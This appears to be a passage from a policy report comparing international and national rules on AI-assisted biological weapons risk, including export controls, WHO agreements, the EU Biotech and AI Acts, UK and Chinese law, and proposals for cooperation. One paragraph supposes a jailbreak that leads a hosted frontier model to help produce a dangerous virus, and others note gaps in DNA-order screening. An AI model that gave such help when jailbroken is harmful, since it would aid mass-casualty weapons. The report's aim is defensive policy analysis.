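The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, soon after investigators exposed the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The resolution obliges every UN member to outlaw the making, acquisition and use of biological weapons by non-state actors, including companies as well as terrorists. Governments must also secure dangerous materials and control their export.

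Resolution 1540 comes closer to covering software than the Convention does. It requires governments to control "related materials", which include technology that someone could use to design a biological weapon, if that technology is on a national control list. A government could therefore put the weights of a dangerous biological model on its list and cite the resolution as a reason, but the resolution does not require it to list any particular model. A Security Council committee, whose mandate runs until 2032, reviews governments' reports and helps match countries that need assistance with those offering it. The committee cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a government that passes a weak law.

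Most of the detailed lists come from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the European Union. Its members agree to require licences for exports of the same pathogens, toxins and equipment. When one member refuses a sale, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The group's commitments are political, so they bind a company only through its own country's export law.

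The lists already cover certain machines that make and assemble DNA, along with software for designing and building genetic elements on those machines. A general genome model doesn't clearly fit that entry, though members could add a new entry without negotiating a treaty. A new entry would help control a model that its developer keeps private, but it would do little about published weights, because the group's controls exempt information in the public domain. China and Russia are also outside the group.

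### The World Health Organization

The broadest international guidance on dual-use research is the World Health Organization's 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It is meant for companies, funders and publishers as well as governments, and its approach to risk is broad enough to include computational work. But the framework is voluntary, and nobody monitors compliance.

The United States withdrew from WHO on 22 January 2026 and no longer has a vote on its work. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect after the required year's notice. His order also ended American participation in negotiations on WHO's pandemic treaty.

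The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) matters most for information about outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event could become an international emergency. American officials can still learn of outbreaks through public reports and direct contacts, but a government that distrusts the United States may prefer to tell only WHO. If an engineered virus appeared in such a country, the United States might hear about it later than it would have as a member.

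### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members adopted a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot yet join it because they have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Once members adopt the annex, the treaty will need 60 ratifications to take effect.

The annex is meant to settle the terms of an old bargain. Countries where outbreaks begin would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

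Governments missed the original deadline for the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and on 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models, one from a group of African countries and one from the European Union. Both would use binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, who may share them, and when a user begins to owe something in return. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would later negotiate with each manufacturer.

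At a September meeting, delegates were also still discussing a more basic question, how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. The draft covered any pathogen capable of sustained spread among people and of causing a pandemic emergency. Because that wording does not depend on the pathogen's origin, it could include an engineered virus. After another round of talks in November, governments said they still aimed to finish by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports.

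The contracts would bind companies directly, which is unusual in international biosecurity. An American manufacturer could in principle sign one even though the United States has left WHO. But the contracts concern sharing medicines, and would not require a developer to test an AI model or a laboratory to stop an experiment.

AI could also make the bargain harder to enforce. If a company trains a model on thousands of viral sequences and uses it to design a vaccine, it may be impossible to establish which countries' data contributed. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues more generally that tracking the use of sequences may be impractical. He would impose the duty to share when a government authorises a product or allows its sale, because governments have reliable power over manufacturers at that point. This approach would work whether or not the manufacturer used AI.

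The annex also conflicts with the proposed limits on biological data, because its supporters want scientists everywhere to get sequences quickly, while Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict some new virus data. The two aims can coexist, since Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for the pathogen behind an outbreak. Negotiators would have to write that exception into the rules for the annex's databases in advance, since they will have little time to agree on one once an outbreak begins.

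### The European Union's proposed screening law

Unlike the American screening policy, the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* would place duties on every company that sells listed products in the EU, whoever the buyer is. The Commission proposed the regulation on 16 December 2025, and it still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports that ministers agreed on a position in June 2026, but the agreement covered a companion directive, not the screening rules. According to the Cyprus News Agency (2026), that directive concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs.

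Under the proposed regulation, suppliers could sell "biotechnology products of concern" only to customers with a legitimate need. They would check each customer's identity, employer and intended use. A DNA supplier would also have to examine the sequences to know which orders require these checks. The rule would apply to exports from the EU and to a university that passes a listed product to another institution.

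| | EU proposal | US policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | All sales of listed products | Purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding |
| Suspicious orders | The supplier must refuse them and report within 24 hours to a contact point linked to the police | Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities |
| Records | Three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Must contain a screening mechanism | Must refuse most jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
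| Checks on suppliers | National inspections, audits and test purchases | NIST verification and testing |
| Main penalty | Fines of up to 5% of the supplier's worldwide turnover | Loss of federal funding for the buyer |

The test purchases are one of the proposal's best features. Some suppliers have shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation, and inspectors with the power to place disguised orders could catch suppliers like these before an attacker finds them.

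The proposal's three-year period for keeping records may be too short if investigators need to trace the origins of a slow project. The proposal also creates no common system for detecting an order split among suppliers. If a customer's orders stayed similar, suppliers could go five years without repeating most customer checks. This saves work, but a scientist's employer or purpose can change in that time. National authorities would handle most enforcement, so its quality could vary between countries.

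### Europe's power over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission clearer power over a frontier model than any American statute does. The Act's duties for providers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to American and Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU. The accompanying code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess.

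The Commission can demand documents from a developer and obtain access to the model to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. A developer that refuses may face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

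If a jailbreak made a hosted frontier model help people produce a dangerous virus, the European Commission could act before anyone had used the virus, and would not have to argue that a chatbot's answer was an export. Its order would protect only the EU market, though a developer might find it easier to fix the model everywhere. The main uncertainty is whether the Commission could act fast enough, because a dangerous jailbreak might need a response within hours. The AI Act provides for evaluations and discussions with the developer but sets no emergency timetable.

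Specialised biological models mostly fall outside these powers. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The indicative criteria in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines are more than 10²³ training operations and an ability to generate language, images or video. The largest version of Evo 2 exceeds the computing threshold, but it generates DNA rather than any of those outputs. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

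The proposed Biotech Act would partly fill this gap by creating an advisory group of up to 25 independent experts in biology, security and AI. If the group suspected that a biological model not covered by the AI Act posed a systemic risk, it could send a formal alert to the Commission and member states, naming a contact at the developer. Half the group's members could issue an alert on their own initiative.

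The proposal is much less clear about what would happen after an alert. Governments would have to take "appropriate measures", but they would get no specific power to test or restrict the model. The sentence about responding to alerts also refers to the wrong paragraph, one about dialogue between scientists and industry. Parliament could easily correct the reference, but giving the Commission the same powers over a dangerous biological model that it has over a general-purpose one would be more useful.

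### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom regulates laboratory work regardless of who pays for it. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory must notify the authorities before starting to modify organisms, and must wait for consent before doing the more dangerous kinds of work. A separate 2001 law requires anyone holding listed pathogens or toxins to tell the Home Office, and lets the police demand better security.

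A privately funded British company that wanted to build an AI-designed human virus would therefore face a regulator, while a similar American company might not. But the 2014 regulations mainly cover containment and do not apply to a team that only designs the virus on a computer.

The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, asking suppliers to check sequences and customers, and asking buyers to use suppliers that do so. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for biological risks with their developers' cooperation. The proposed amendment on shutting down data centres would create a much stronger power, but over hardware.

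China's main statute is the Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. Buyers of listed equipment and biological materials must register their purchases so that officials can trace them, and individuals may not buy or own these items. The law's effect on synthetic DNA depends on which items officials list.

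Research ethics rules that took effect in December 2023 apply to companies as well as universities. Projects that would create new species with major effects on health or the environment need a further review by outside experts. The rules also cover AI research, but they require this extra review for AI projects that involve matters such as influencing public opinion or making automated safety decisions. A model that only designs viruses does not clearly fall into those categories.

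As written, British and Chinese law both cover private laboratories better than American law does. But the texts reveal little about enforcement, and outsiders have less evidence of how Chinese officials apply their rules than of how British officials do. Neither country wrote its biosafety rules with design software in mind.

### Four proposed arrangements

Supporters of closer cooperation have suggested several additions to these rules. Most are still outlines, so the table sketches how four could work.

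| Proposal | Who would join | What members would have to do | How others would discover a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted verification | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, or a smaller group of volunteers | Declare relevant laboratories and answer questions about discrepancies | AI compares declarations with research papers, purchases and satellite images, and experts follow up |
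| Shared synthesis standards | Governments, DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Screen customers and sequences to an agreed level | Audits and disguised test orders |
| A senior leaders' biosecurity network | Officials with direct access to heads of government | Meet regularly, rehearse a crisis and report on promises | Review by other members |
| A US-China dialogue with crisis communication | The two governments | Warn each other of serious accidents and answer urgent messages | Each side's own monitoring and intelligence |

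### Verifying the Convention with AI

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The idea has some merit because evidence of a weapons programme may be scattered across thousands of research papers, shipping records and job advertisements in several languages. AI could search these much faster than a small team of analysts. It might detect, for example, that a declared vaccine laboratory was buying far more equipment than vaccine work required.

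Proving a violation would be much harder. Buchanan and colleagues note that legitimate health and defence research often differs little from work on weapons. Anthropic could read its users' exchanges with Claude in the five cases it described, yet it did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. An outside system with access only to papers and purchases would usually have less information.

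Trust is another problem. Russia would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on a system the United States had built, and a government that knew which signs the system was designed to detect could hide them. An international team could publish its methods and let several countries run their own models on the same records. Even then, the output should only be a reason to ask questions or request a visit. Without an agreed right to visit, a government could ignore the questions.

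AI-assisted verification is therefore better suited to choosing where inspectors should look than to replacing them. It could start with volunteers, which would show how many false alarms it produces before anyone relies on it in a dispute.

### Shared screening standards

Shared standards for synthetic DNA are the most developed of the four ideas. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard in 2024 that includes screening of DNA orders, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium has its own protocol. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, based in Geneva, offers free screening software. There is no common legal duty to use such tools and no common test of whether they work.

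Governments could agree on a common test for suppliers of synthetic DNA even if their other rules differed. To pass, a supplier might have to detect a set share of disguised dangerous sequences, including some redesigned by AI, and show that it had checked its customers. If the EU and the United States accepted each other's tests, a supplier that passed in one market could sell in both. This would lower costs for companies that follow the rules and give suppliers in other countries a reason to adopt the same checks.

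Sharing the test sequences would carry some risk because they would help an attacker learn what screeners miss. A small group of laboratories could instead hold the sequences and publish only the results. The standards would not stop a state from making its own DNA, but they could stop it from quietly buying DNA from foreign companies.

### A network of senior leaders

A network of senior leaders would address the shortage of officials who have both the knowledge and the authority to act. During an outbreak, health ministries usually know whom to call in other countries. If the first sign of danger were a leaked AI model or matching DNA orders, it would be less obvious whether to call a health minister, an intelligence agency or the company's regulator.

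The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 are a useful precedent. Leaders of about 50 countries met four times and made specific promises about securing nuclear material, none of which required a new treaty. Ukraine promised at the first summit to give up its highly enriched uranium and had removed all of it by 2012. Leaders expected to meet again, which gave them a reason to make progress they could report.

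Fewer promises about biology can be checked so easily. Uranium can be weighed and shipped away, but copies of a pathogen's sequence may exist on thousands of computers. Members could still promise to pass a screening law by a fixed date, fund a laboratory inspectorate or take part in a yearly exercise. The summits ended after 2016, and any other arrangement that depends on leaders' personal interest could end the same way.

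### Talking to China

A dialogue between the United States and China would involve only two governments but cover a large share of the world's AI and biotechnology. Buchanan and colleagues describe China as strong in biotechnology and as having a strategy for competing in it. That rivalry makes cooperation harder, but neither government would gain from a terrorist attack or an accidental pandemic.

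The talks could start with subjects that reveal few secrets, such as how each country tests AI models for biological danger or checks DNA orders. A crisis channel would have the narrower purpose of preventing an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an unusual virus escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory, that country's officials could quickly explain that it was an accident and share the virus's sequence before rumours spread.

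A communication channel between governments fails if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when the US defence secretary called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Talks between health and science officials might survive such disputes better than military contacts, especially if the same people spoke regularly. The current American ban on funding life-science research in countries of concern makes such talks rarer. The US government could keep the ban and still allow safety meetings, which require no shared experiments.

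Neither country could easily tell if the other had broken a promise. Each would rely on its intelligence services, and a government that had caused an outbreak would have strong reasons to delay admitting it. The dialogue would still be useful if it prevented one misunderstanding, but it could not replace monitoring for new diseases.

### Treaties, coalitions and standards

As a binding treaty, the Convention makes biological weapons illegal for almost every government, including those with the resources to build the worst ones. No smaller arrangement can do this. A country that discovers a rival's secret programme can appeal to a rule the rival has accepted. Abandoning that rule because compliance is hard to verify would make matters worse.

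A new treaty on AI and biology is much less promising. Countries began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement in 2022 and may not finish its annex until 2027, even though pandemics are a familiar problem. Negotiators of an AI treaty would first have to define dangerous capabilities that experts can't yet measure reliably. By the time 60 countries had ratified the treaty, developers would be several generations past the models it was written for.

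Smaller coalitions can act sooner. The Australia Group could add a class of high-risk model weights to its control lists if its members agreed, and update the entry as the science changed, but countries outside the group would have no say. Some governments already see export controls as a way for rich countries to keep useful technology to themselves, which is part of the dispute in the Convention's working group. A coalition could reduce that resentment by offering screening software, training and laboratory equipment to countries that adopt its safeguards.

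Technical standards work best where companies want access to a large market. They can change without a diplomatic conference, and an inspector can test compliance by placing an order. They would have the least effect on a military laboratory with its own machines, where the Convention remains the only broad legal barrier.

The EU and the United States have the best opportunity to start, since both are writing screening rules now. NIST has to produce its tests before the American policy's last stage in October 2027, and European inspectors would need similar tests if the Biotech Act passes. If the two sides develop these tests separately, suppliers may face conflicting definitions of a dangerous sequence for years. A joint set of confidential test orders would avoid much of that, and neither side would have to wait for a treaty.
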